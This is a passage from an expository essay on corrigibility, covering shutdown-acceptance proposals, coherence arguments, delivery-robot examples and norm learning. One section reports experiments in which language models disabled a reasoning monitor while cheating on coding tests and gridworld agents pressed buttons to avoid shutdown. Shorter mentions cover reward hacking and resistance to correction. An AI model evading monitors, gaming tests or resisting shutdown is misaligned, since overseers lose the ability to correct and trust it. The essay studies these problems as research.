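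Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, therefore proposes "corrigibility as singular target". Developers would train the system to be corrigible to a designated person or group, called the principal, and would give it no other ultimate goal. He thinks that obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down all follow from one fairly simple property. Such a system would bring coffee when asked, after checking that the cup won't burn anyone. It would also build a biological weapon if its principal asked for one, after warning of the consequences and asking for confirmation several times.

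Harms accepts this risk because he thinks mixed goals are worse. If developers train a system to be both corrigible and ethical, its crude version of ethics may lead it to resist correction and deceive people in the name of doing good. A purely corrigible system could still refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users if its principal instructed it to, and the principal could later revise that instruction.

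He would start with examples of corrigible behaviour and test the system in increasingly unfamiliar settings, where researchers would look for failures and train them away. The developers would increase its intelligence slowly and stop or go back when something looked wrong. He takes the objection about competence seriously. A system that learns to protect itself from damage has learned something useful, but the same habit could lead it to resist its principal. In 2024 he knew of no published experiment that demonstrated this pressure, and he said he didn't know whether it or the basin would prove stronger.

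Harms's own plan has no better evidence behind it. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had tested the idea, whether through benchmarks, training runs or papers. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion released the next month, Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, doubted that aiming for corrigibility would make an early superintelligence behave any better. Harms now thinks his comparison with a basin hides an important difficulty in the plan.

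### Whether this brings back a utility function

A system with a single target looks much like a maximiser of that target. Harms regards his proposal as compatible with the axioms of expected utility, and he tried to define a mathematical measure of corrigibility based on how much power the principal has to act on their own values. He later reported that the attempt had "failed catastrophically". An agent maximising his measure would have had an incentive to seize control and ruin the world. The old difficulty therefore returns when a capable agent maximises a target written as a formula. Harms still hopes that training on many examples is more forgiving than a formula.

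Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five utility functions, for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on a less important one can make up for a loss on a more important one. Nayebi claims this is the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, including cases where the human and the AI have different information. If the proofs hold, a utility function can express corrigibility within that model. Developers would still have to define deference and truthfulness for a real system and train the system to optimise for those definitions.

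The dispute is therefore only partly about whether a utility function exists, since almost any behaviour maximises some function. What the system's choices depend on matters more. Christiano's agent bases its choices on what its overseer wants it to do now, which can be sensibly determined even when the overseer's plans for the future change completely.

### Rewarding acceptance directly

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a procedure for turning almost any goal into a corrigible version of itself. The developers first give the agent a free way to refuse shutdowns and other updates. Since refusing costs nothing, the agent has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing them. They then reward each action with the long-run value it would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused updates, and add a small bonus for accepting them:

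reward = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts.

Q is the total future reward that the agent predicts under its original goal, and δ is the bonus. The agent chooses each action for this immediate reward alone. Suppose it can walk straight to a target past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or first make a detour to press a button that disables the tile. With invented values and a bonus of 1, its options look like this:

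| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if the request comes. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that the agent performs no worse before a request arrives. Unlike utility indifference, this method gives the agent no incentive to press its own shutdown button after bad luck, because the agent values each action as if it had refused the shutdown, and refusing can't undo the bad luck.

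But the agent still plans as if nobody will stop it. Repairing a broken shutdown button was one of the four requirements of 2015, but the agent has no reason to spend time on it. It may also disable a button by accident or when doing so doesn't set back its goal. Hudson extends the procedure to agents that build other agents, but this assumes that the developers already know which actions create incorrigible ones. If the original goal is harmful, the agent will pursue it until someone intervenes.

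Hudson tested the procedure in a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles. To reach a goal, the agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of triggering a shutdown. Only one tile was an approved shutdown channel, and the agent could accept or refuse its requests. Each tile also had a separate button that could disable it. The agent was supposed to disable only the unapproved tile and accept shutdown from the approved one. Hudson compared the transformation with ordinary training, small and large rewards for shutting down, and a version that couldn't refuse. He trained each configuration 64 times with different random seeds.

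Agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89.06 per cent of runs with both tiles active, and in 92.19 per cent when the unapproved tile was already off. Both rates are close to the maximum, because the request came only about 90 per cent of the time. None of the other configurations reached 10 per cent in either setting. In 62.5 per cent of runs with both tiles active, agents that couldn't refuse shutdown pressed the button to avoid the request.

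The comparison may overstate the transformation's advantage. The large shutdown reward was 128 and the reward for reaching the goal was 32, so an agent that had fully learned these incentives should have accepted shutdown. The agent trained with the large reward did so in only 9.38 per cent of runs in both settings. Hudson had first trained all the agents on examples of refusing shutdown, and the later training was probably too short for this one to unlearn that behaviour. In a second gridworld, where agents collected fruit, a large reward for accepting updates did about as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but worse when it was scarce.

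Hudson also tried the idea on three language models using only prompts. The models had to cheat on impossible coding tests while a monitor watched their reasoning. When told to pass the tests without getting caught, they disabled the monitor 73.4 per cent of the time when they had the option. With the transformed goal, they did so 1 per cent of the time. But that prompt instructed them to act as though they would disable the monitor without actually disabling it. The result mostly shows that the models can follow this unusual instruction. The experiment didn't test whether training would give them the disposition.

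### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a constitution in January 2026 describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks for something between obedience and independence, with very high priority on not undermining human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Claude may disagree, raise concerns and refuse to take part in things it finds sufficiently unethical, but it should not lie to the people responsible for it, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining.

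Anthropic's main reason for wanting Claude to accept oversight is that training is imperfect. A model might have bad values without knowing it, and people can't yet check its motives well enough to find out. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to accept oversight even when Claude is confident in its own judgement, and doesn't want this acceptance to depend on Claude's other values. This is close to Christiano's idea of corrigibility as a disposition, though Anthropic also explains its reasons and hopes Claude will agree with them.

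Anthropic rejects blind obedience partly because people who control an AI may misuse it. It also worries that an AI that cares only about conforming would have no other ethical grounding if it stopped conforming. Harms fears that an AI with its own ethical values will defend them against correction. The two approaches differ most clearly over biological weapons. Harms's ideal system would eventually build one if its principal insisted. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should never help with one, whoever asks, but should still let people shut it down or retrain it.

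## The argument that intelligence does not require goals, 2018 and 2019

Christiano's corrigible agent is worth building only if a very capable system can do something other than single-mindedly pursue outcomes. The coherence arguments seemed to rule that out, because they implied that any system clever enough to avoid exploitation would behave as an expected-utility maximiser. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, accepted that implication but argued that it doesn't help predict what a system will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

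Shah thought the dangers that people associate with maximisers mostly come from goal-directed behaviour, which steers the world towards particular outcomes and adapts when circumstances change. For example, a chess program that loses its queen looks for another way to win. Shah thought it quite likely that people would build goal-directed machines, for economic reasons, but he denied that intelligence alone makes a machine goal-directed.

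### A utility function for any behaviour

Take any policy. Let h be the history so far, a complete record of what the system has observed and done, and let a be its next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1 at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway, and any other behaviour scores less. It therefore maximises U, and the same construction works for every policy.

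One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Over ten steps it scores 10 on a utility function built to reward twitching, while a robot that twitched nine times and then waved would score 9. But if the robot had waved, the same method would have produced a function that rewards waving. We can write the function down only once we know what the robot does, so it can't help us predict anything.

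The formula needs a small repair, suggested by someone who had used the same idea in an earlier paper. Suppose that twitching on the fourth step will smash the robot. The robot twitches anyway and ends with 4 points. A robot that maximised its total would hold still on that step and then twitch six more times, for 9 points, so the formula does not describe this robot's behaviour. The repair is to keep utility at 0 for ever after any departure from the policy. Holding still then leaves the robot with 3 points, and twitching gives it 4. Shah replied that he had been assuming an infinite history, where both versions work.

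Another commenter proposed a utility function that applies only to the twitching robot and assigns a twitch at step t a value of 1/3^t. A twitch at step 0 is worth 1, while all later twitches together are worth at most 1/2 (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …), so the robot never gains by skipping a twitch to protect future ones. If every twitch had equal value, the robot would hold still whenever that let it twitch more often later, and a clever version might secure its power supply first. Shah agreed that a superintelligence trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat, but his robot is just a random-number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks down, it stops twitching, and we can say afterwards that it was maximising a function that favoured breaking down at that moment.

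Nobody can exploit the twitching robot, because it has no preferences. It might even be intelligent, if part of it predicted the future very accurately but had no connection to the motors. Shah accepted that nobody would build such a thing. But that is a fact about what people want from machines, and the coherence arguments were supposed to hold without such facts.

He later made the same point by imagining a universe without chance, which an AI can predict perfectly. If superintelligent AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But the axioms of continuity and independence concern gambles, and that universe has none. The remaining axioms require only that the AI can rank its options and that its preferences don't run in a circle, which seems a very thin basis for predicting that it will take over the world.

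Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides a short description of an agent's choices. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so a full list of choices between them has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking with ten entries is enough. With gambles over the outcomes, there are infinitely many options, yet ten numbers still determine every choice. But the theorem doesn't restrict those numbers, and whether an AI is dangerous depends mostly on how it ranks the outcomes.

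The warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe also depends on the kind of function. Suppose a function assigns 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others, but mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. This function is slightly wrong, but the worst the error can cause is a stubbed toe. The warning applies when the error concerns a broad concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Shah thought that all such functions lead to goal-directed behaviour, so he preferred to say that a slightly wrong goal can be catastrophic. He also expected a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because anyone who writes a function down has to keep it fairly simple.

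### States of the world and histories

Some critics replied that nobody had meant utility functions like these. Yudkowsky's examples concern states of the world, such as which fruit an agent holds, and the agent doesn't care how it got there. If utility depends only on states, the construction fails. For example, a robot might shuttle forever between a kitchen and a hall, although it could stay in either. If each room has a number, and the robot's utility is the sum of the numbers for the rooms it occupies at each step, the robot does best to stay in the room with the higher number. Shuttling is optimal only if the numbers are equal, and then everything else the robot could do is equally good. A function over histories can make shuttling the best option by awarding a point for each change of room.

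The money pump relies on the same restriction. The agent that pays three cents to get its own apple back looks foolish if it cares only about which fruit it holds. But if it most prefers a history in which it holds each fruit in turn, it has paid three cents for what it wanted. The payment can also make sense if the state includes money, because the agent might prefer an apple and 97 cents to an apple and a dollar.

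The theorem assumes a set of outcomes, which can be states of the world at a single moment or entire histories. Restricting them to states is a further assumption, and sometimes a bad one. For example, a robot on night patrol should keep moving between rooms, so what matters is what it did all night rather than where it is at dawn. We could add the time since each room was last checked to the state, but a state that records enough of the past amounts to a history. Shah therefore doubted that using states would make the argument work unless they were very coarse and included only the features that people care about.

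So the argument from coherence to danger is missing a premise, that the AI cares about coarse features of the future. Omohundro assumed this at the outset when he defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish in the world. Yudkowsky has since defended the premise by arguing that if reinforcement learning scores a system on later outcomes, it will remove any tendency to go round in circles. That may well be right, and Shah agrees that reasons of this kind exist. But it is a prediction about how people will train machines, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

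Richard Ngo examined the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He concluded that Shah was broadly correct, although he thought the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. He later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used, but not in the post's overall argument.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

Shah deliberately left "goal-directed" as an intuitive notion. A reply from December 2019, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, suggests a more exact definition, in which a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected-utility maximiser.

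We can judge whether the twitching robot is goal-directed by comparing the lengths of computer programs that predict its behaviour. One program prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and selects the movement that maximises a function favouring the robot's actual behaviour. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed. With a chess program, we could trace the code by hand to find its next move, but we would usually do better to ask which move helps it win. The choice of programming language changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, so people who use different languages should roughly agree about which systems are goal-directed.

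Shah thought this definition a useful account of the concept but a poor argument for AI risk, because the argument would also apply to harmless systems. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet those laptops won't take over. Someone defending the definition replied that it should count a mouse as goal-directed without implying that mice are dangerous, and that danger increases with the power of the optimiser in our best model of a system. A system such as a mouse may therefore fit a maximiser model well without being a powerful optimiser.

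The account is also hard to apply to a machine that nobody has built yet. As one commenter pointed out, checking whether a maximiser model fits means working out how the machine would behave and comparing that with what various maximisers would do. Anyone who can do that can probably check directly whether the machine will deceive people.

Limited storage is another reason to expect some regularity in real systems. A policy with an unrelated random action for every possible history would need an enormous table. If a machine can make any of ten observations at each step, there are 10^100 possible sequences after 100 steps, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real machines must therefore compress their behaviour, and having a goal is one way to do it. But a program that prints "twitch" for ever compresses behaviour even further, so this argument shows only that goals are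 more likely, not that they are necessary.

Systems also differ in how much of the world their goals cover. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown and acquires more computers, but another commenter observed that nobody has seen superhuman chess programs shut down other software to free up computing power. These programs look very goal-directed on the board but not at all beyond it. They may still be unsafe. A third commenter described how a program like AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, could interfere with other software without representing that software at all. If a very wide search exhausts the computer's memory, the operating system may close other programs to free some. The chess program then has more memory, searches better and wins more often, so training reinforces the wide search. The example is hypothetical, and a simple cap on memory would prevent the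 problem, but it shows how training on results could produce one of Omohundro's subgoals in a system that represents only chess positions.

### Safe properties as part of the reasoning

In January 2019 Shah turned from criticism to proposals, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. He wrote that when he entered the field, he had thought that the problem was to give AI the right utility function. The writing he had read assumed this so completely that he had trouble imagining any other approach. He listed three:

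- An AI that carries out requests with common sense. It wouldn't stop people from giving it a new task, because it would understand that they don't want that. One version would infer and follow human norms.
- Corrigible AI as Christiano describes it.
- A collection of AI services, each working for a limited time. One might spend an hour making a plan, and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step and leave instructions for the one after.

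We can describe each of these as a maximiser. The first could maximise obedience to people's orders, subject to never doing anything they would reliably call crazy. MIRI's version of corrigibility already uses a utility function, and we could treat the services as maximising their total reward over all time. Shah didn't want the maximiser versions, because they invite the old objection that getting the goal slightly wrong means disaster.

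He thought that reply would probably be correct if engineers built a machine that could maximise any function and then tried to give it the right one. But they might build systems whose safe properties are "inherent in the way that they reason". It would then make no sense to ask what happens if the utility function is slightly wrong. He claimed that nobody knew enough to rule out such systems, though he didn't claim to know how to build them.

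Shah's 2018 essay gives a small example of how changing the way a system reasons can remove a problem. Suppose that a system earns a point for each parcel it delivers, and is considering whether to rewrite its scoring rule to give itself a million points for doing nothing. If it judges the change by the new rule, it will favour the change. If it uses its present rule instead, as Daniel Dewey proposed in *Learning What to Value*, it will reject the change because deliveries would stop. The system starts with the same rule in both cases and differs only in how it evaluates the change. It is still a maximiser, though, so the example illustrates only part of what Shah had in mind.

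### Two designs for a delivery robot

A fuller illustration compares two robots that deliver parcels in a town where the quickest route often crosses a playground. The numbers are invented.

One robot scores every plan with a utility function. A delivery adds 100 points, each minute subtracts 1, and the designers set a penalty of 10,000 for injuring someone. Crossing the playground carries a 1 per cent risk of injury, which lowers the plan's expected score by 100 points.

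| Plan | Minutes | Estimated risk of injury | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by road | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Cross the playground, with the risk estimated correctly | 5 | 1% | −5 |
| Cross the playground, with the risk wrongly estimated as zero | 5 | 0 | 95 |

If its estimates are right, the robot goes by road. But if it considers a thousand ways of crossing the playground and underestimates the risk of just one, it will choose that one, because the mistake gives it the highest score. The robot's choice also depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If someone leaves out a zero and types 1,000, crossing the playground scores 85 even with the correct risk, and the robot drives through the children.

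The other robot has learned from careful couriers and proposes a route that one of them might take. It never proposes routes across playgrounds, so it doesn't need a penalty to reject them. It also has no numerical trade-off between minutes and injuries that a designer could enter incorrectly.

We can still describe this robot as a maximiser. Shah's construction gives it a function that awards 1 for every action it takes, and we could also write one that scores playground routes at minus infinity. But no part of the robot uses either function, so a mistake in writing one down would make our description wrong without changing the robot's behaviour. In the scoring robot, by contrast, changing the penalty changes where it drives. To that extent Shah is right, and the question about a slightly wrong utility function doesn't apply to the second robot.

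The robot that learned from the couriers can still have learned the wrong property. If it learned to avoid places with swings, when the couriers were avoiding places where children play, it will treat a schoolyard without swings as an ordinary road. If one street segment in a thousand has an error like this, and a route has twenty segments, about 2 per cent of its routes will include one, which could be a serious fault. But this robot meets such segments only when they happen to lie on an ordinary route, whereas the scoring robot chooses the segments it has misjudged because they look like shortcuts.

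This advantage disappears quickly if engineers add more search. Suppose they have the second robot generate a thousand acceptable routes and take the fastest. The robot wrongly classes the shortcut through the schoolyard as acceptable, so it is likely to choose that route. Rewarding the robot for fast deliveries during training could have the same effect, because it would gradually favour whatever errors make the robot faster, even if the robot never compares two routes.

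Shah's claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Designers who build a property into a system's reasoning still have to get the property right, but building it in can limit the harm from a mistake, as long as nothing else in the system or its training searches hard for cases where the property fails. It may also leave the system with no reason to protect the mistake from correction, since the robot doesn't value schoolyard routes and would lose nothing it values if somebody retrained it.

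The design also has a drawback. A robot built this way will go around the playground even when the parcel is a defibrillator and the playground is empty at three in the morning, unless its teachers once showed it an exception. A robot that weighs risks against benefits would cross the playground in that case.

A commenter on the January essay gave logic programs as an existing case of the second kind. These programs try to prove or disprove statements. We can invent a utility function for them, as we can for a screwdriver, but it doesn't help us understand them. Shah agreed, but noted that someone could ask such a program which action would maximise a given function and then carry out the answer. The combination would be goal-directed, even though the program only answers questions. A system can therefore be unsafe even if one part of it reasons safely.

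### Systems that learn what people want

The robot in the off-switch game, which is unsure of the utility function it maximises, doesn't fit neatly on either side of Shah's distinction. In the discussion of his January essay, Shah said that a system optimising a known, definite utility function is clearly goal-directed, while one that isn't maximising any simple function is not. He put systems that are uncertain about their utility function in between, because a goal drives their actions but comes from someone else. He thought the status of systems that imitate people was also unclear.

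A commenter compared learning what a person wants with learning how to make a racing car go faster. In both cases the machine experiments, observes the results and improves its model, so the two tasks seem fundamentally alike. In practice, though, a machine whose goal is to make the car go as fast as possible has reasons to acquire resources and keep people away from the controls, while a machine whose goal is for the person to get what she wants seems to lack those reasons, because she would object. Shah broadly agreed.

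A delivery robot of this kind might ask whether it may cross the playground, and go by road if the customer says no. But its behaviour depends on how it interprets people. If it treats silence as consent, it will conclude that most customers don't mind, and will pursue the resulting mistaken goal as efficiently as any other maximiser. Shah acknowledged that a learner with a wrong rule for inferring preferences from behaviour would acquire some other goal, possibly with catastrophic results. Carey's robot with the wrong sign is an example.

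### What Shah has said since

One participant in the 2019 discussion was about equally pessimistic about systems with and without goals. He pointed out that researchers already had theory about goal-directed agents and might one day use it to prove that a particular design was safe, whereas a theory of corrigibility might not be possible. He also worried that systems that rely on people inherit human weaknesses, such as being easy to manipulate. Shah agreed that a formal theory would be preferable, but he didn't think there was time for one and thought an adequate informal solution would very likely be enough. He replied that the worry about human weaknesses also applies to goal-directed systems, since they must get their goals from people.

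A year after the 2018 essay, Shah still considered its main argument sound and important. He also tried to correct readers who commonly took him to be claiming that the arguments for AI risk were wrong. His claim was that those arguments rest on intuitions about what AI will care about, not on theorems. He thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents, but that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only describes how such an agent should think.

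Shah's view of the alternatives became more qualified. A reviewer of the essay took him to believe that the best route to safe AI was to avoid goal-directed systems altogether. Shah replied that he doubted he had ever believed this and certainly no longer did. He argued that people have goals and want help with them, so a person and an AI working together should be goal-directed, though the AI by itself may not need to be. His example was a "genie" that does what its user means, not just what the user says. The user could give it a new instruction every minute, a single instruction to pursue the user's considered values for ever, or something in between. The more often the user gives instructions, the more of the goal-directedness comes from the user.

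He also came to think it more likely that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would be enough for general intelligence, which he hadn't expected when he wrote the essays. He thought this approach likely, "though not beyond reasonable doubt", to produce strongly goal-directed systems. Most of the field was working on systems with goals, and it wasn't obvious how to build the alternatives, so he wanted safety researchers to work on both kinds of system.

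The reviewer accepted Shah's point about the theorem but thought he had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky had meant only that expected utility is the right model for an agent that already has goals, and that the world would probably need powerful goal-directed AI to defend it against dangerous AI. Shah answered that a system can plan without being goal-directed, as Google Maps does when it finds good routes with no tendency to preserve itself or gather resources. The reviewer replied that Google Maps only searches a map that people have given it, while a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world, and in any sufficiently detailed model, resources and survival are useful for almost everything. The reviewer added that having people carry out the plans would not help much, because people who follow a plan they don't understand are in effect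 part of the machine.

That last point is a serious problem for the genie. If a planner ranks plans only by their results, its best plan may include gaining power, whoever carries it out. Shah answered that this depends on how the system finds its plans, which is the same issue as with the delivery robots. He would need a planner that finds good long-term plans without searching through the dangerous ones, and he said it wasn't obvious how to make one.

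## AI that infers and follows human norms, from 2018

Shah's 2019 list of alternatives included an AI that infers and follows human norms, the expectations a group shares about what its members may, must or must not do. The idea draws on a comparison between programming a machine and hiring a person, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) developed in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell had earlier worked on the off-switch game, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor of law and economics.

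Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each side must do and receive in every possible situation. In practice people don't write such contracts. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. People can't foresee every situation, and describing the ones they do foresee takes time and money. They also leave out things a court couldn't verify, and sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

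Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, so designers should normally expect them to be wrong. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to go in circles hitting the targets that gave points, and never finished the race.

Economics offers a partial remedy. When one part of a job is easy to measure and another is hard, it can be better to reward the easily measured part less. Teachers on a fixed salary, for example, have less reason to neglect what tests leave out than teachers paid by their pupils' test scores. A self-driving car might likewise treat other drivers better if its designers rewarded speed less, but reducing that reward doesn't specify what treating them well involves.

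Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the law. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Then someone puts a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid by the box would walk round it, even if her contract didn't mention vases. She knows that her employer might charge her for the vase, that she could lose her job or reputation, and that she would feel ashamed. Her contract also has implied terms, which come from society's courts and customs.

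These terms depend on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients need urgently, the carrier may be right to break the vase. But if the vase is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, she may not be. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think writing a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can work out how a community would judge an action, whatever its norms are.

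A robot can't be fired or shamed, so one proposal is to give it a penalty in its reward function whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrongful. The robot could still break a norm if the reward for doing so were larger than the penalty.

### Why norms may be easier to learn than values

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that alignment would require machines that can read norms. In January 2019, Shah argued that following norms might be enough to avoid catastrophe. He divided the problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do. Ordinary AI research already makes progress on the first, while catastrophes happen when a capable system hasn't learned the second. If AI systems avoid mistakes that humans can't recover from, people can stay in charge, keep building better systems, and use AI to make better decisions and technology. Once they had worked out what they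 valued, they could still build a system to pursue it.

Shah also thought norms would be easier to learn than values. People struggle to say what they value, or even to know it, but children learn not to litter or take other people's things. Researchers already know many norms, so they can check whether a system has learned them. Societies also rely on shared norms, backed by law, when one person acts on another's behalf. He compared norms only with a full account of human values, and did not claim norm-following would be easier to achieve than corrigibility.

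A norm contains much less information than a utility function, which usually picks out a best outcome or history. A norm only separates acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. If a robot has a thousand ways to tidy a kitchen and the household's norms rule out 300, they permit the other 700 without favouring any of them. Most norms are prohibitions, though some require action, such as the duty to help an injured person. Even a prohibition can be hard to apply to a machine that is doing nothing, since a robot standing still in a doorway may be trapping someone in the room.

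Norms also belong to groups. A driver may not care whether her country drives on the left or the right, but she cares strongly that everyone uses the same side. A machine that learned only her preferences would miss this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue further that people's preferences about such actions often come from predicting how others will react. An AI that learns norms can also avoid part of the problem of combining millions of people's values, because the group has already settled on its norms.

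Formally, a norm is a utility function with only two values, 1 for acceptable histories and 0 for the rest. Maximising it still isn't safe, because a robot that maximised the probability of having obeyed every norm could always become a little more certain by checking again, like Yudkowsky's robot with the cauldron. Norms therefore have to filter plans that the system chooses for some other reason. Shah saw this as a practical difficulty, because most AI methods optimise something and it isn't obvious how to express norm-following as an optimisation problem.

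### Inferring a norm from evidence

A system can look for norms in what people do, what they write, and the state they leave the world in. The state of the world is informative because people have already acted on it. For example, a robot that finds a clean carpet in a house can infer that somebody has been protecting it.

Suppose the robot thinks beforehand that there is a 0.3 probability that the household forbids muddy shoes on the carpet. With such a rule, the carpet would be clean 90 per cent of the time, and without one, 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rule exists, given a clean carpet, is

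(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

If a second carpet in the house is also clean and counts as separate evidence of the same strength, the probability rises to about 0.97. Had the first carpet been muddy, the probability would have fallen to about 0.05. But the result depends on the 10 per cent figure. If the carpet had been laid yesterday, it would have been clean 90 per cent of the time with or without a rule, and the probability would have stayed at 0.3.

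The robot then has to decide how to act on a probability of 0.79. It could weigh the expected penalty for breaking the rule against the gain from walking straight across. If the penalty is 10 and the gain is 5, the expected penalty is 7.9, so the robot goes round the edge. At the original probability of 0.3, the expected penalty is only 3, so it would cross. It would also cross if the gain were 20, even if it were certain of the rule. Alternatively, the robot could obey every rule whose probability exceeds some threshold, whatever the gain. With a threshold of 0.95, it would walk over the carpet after seeing one clean carpet and go round after seeing two.

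Behaviour gives evidence of a norm when people pass up something they seem to want. If a visitor takes the long way round a carpet, that suggests a rule against walking on it. But Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, object that learning a reward function from behaviour misses much of what norms involve, including how they depend on time and on what would have happened otherwise. For example, whether you may keep a book depends on whether you borrowed it and promised to return it. A rule about whole histories can represent this, but a reward that depends only on where the book is now can't.

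### Learning the rules of an apple orchard

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, tested this kind of inference in a simulated world. Their agents ate apples, which grew back more slowly as a nearby river became polluted. The agents could clean the river, and each had a territory marked on the map. Some agents looked like cleaners and some like farmers, so that norms could assign them different duties.

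Three experienced agents followed five norms. One forbade taking apples from someone else's territory, and another required cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30 per cent of it was dirty. A newcomer watched the agents for 300 steps, starting with a low belief in each of 68 possible norms. It assumed that they wanted apples but also obeyed a shared set of norms, and it raised its belief in a norm when their actions made more sense with that norm than without it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan repeated each experiment 13 times.

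With five norms in force, the newcomer ended up accepting 83 per cent of them on average, with at least 95 per cent confidence in each. Methods that learn norms by trial and error and punishment had needed millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the norms the newcomer accepted were real. These averages correspond to accepting about thirteen norms, nine of which don't exist. The share that were real fell as the newcomer watched for longer. A quarter of the way through, it was 47 per cent, though the newcomer had found only 25 per cent of the real norms by then.

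Some of the newcomer's mistakes resemble the one about the new carpet. It concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, because it never saw anyone do so, but the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty. It also tended to accept several overlapping versions of a rule, since it judged each possible rule separately. It was only 40 per cent confident, on average, in a norm that required farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which the newcomer took as evidence against the norm.

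Whether such mistakes matter depends on the rule. An agent that wrongly infers nine prohibitions will waste effort in an orchard, but in a hospital it might refuse treatment that a patient needs. Failing to recognise a real duty can be even worse.

With all five norms in force, the agents collected more apples in total and far fewer fields dried out. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then let agents die and replaced them with newcomers. The prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties died out even when agents lived for 600. Each duty applied to fewer agents, so newcomers saw it performed less often. The agents also kept switching between the norms they were trying out, and abandoned half-finished duties when they switched.

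In the last experiment, three agents that started with no firm beliefs about norms came to agree on several by watching each other. Many of these were "silly" norms that did nobody any good. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) had argued that silly rules can still be valuable in human groups. Following a pointless rule can show others that the group takes its rules seriously, which helps them predict whether it will enforce the important ones. So an AI that ignored every rule that had no obvious purpose might misjudge whether the group it had joined would enforce its important rules.

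The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the safety problem, which is getting an AI to want to obey the norms it infers. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan programmed the newcomer to want this, and they remark that designers can often do so with machines. That is true of a planner with a penalty for breaking norms written into its code, but much less certain for a neural network, whose motives come from training. They also supplied the 68 candidate rules, whereas a robot in a real house would have to think of the possible rules itself. They suggest that language models could provide candidates and judge in plain words whether an action breaks a rule.

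### Norms for particular roles

Human norms depend on a person's role. A doctor, for example, may ask questions that a shop assistant may not. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that each AI system should likewise meet the standards appropriate to its job, rather than try to satisfy a person's preferences or a weighted sum of everyone's. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Such an assistant allows for the possibility that it doesn't know what its user wants, and leaves hard choices to her. It doesn't manipulate her, and it may refuse to help her harm other people.

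Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already train language models this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate higher. The raters usually apply a standard for assistants, judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it. Developers nonetheless often describe the ratings as human preferences.

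Some AI companies also publish such standards. In May 2024, OpenAI released its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It ranks OpenAI's rules above instructions from developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. The first version also included a rule that models should comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar purpose.

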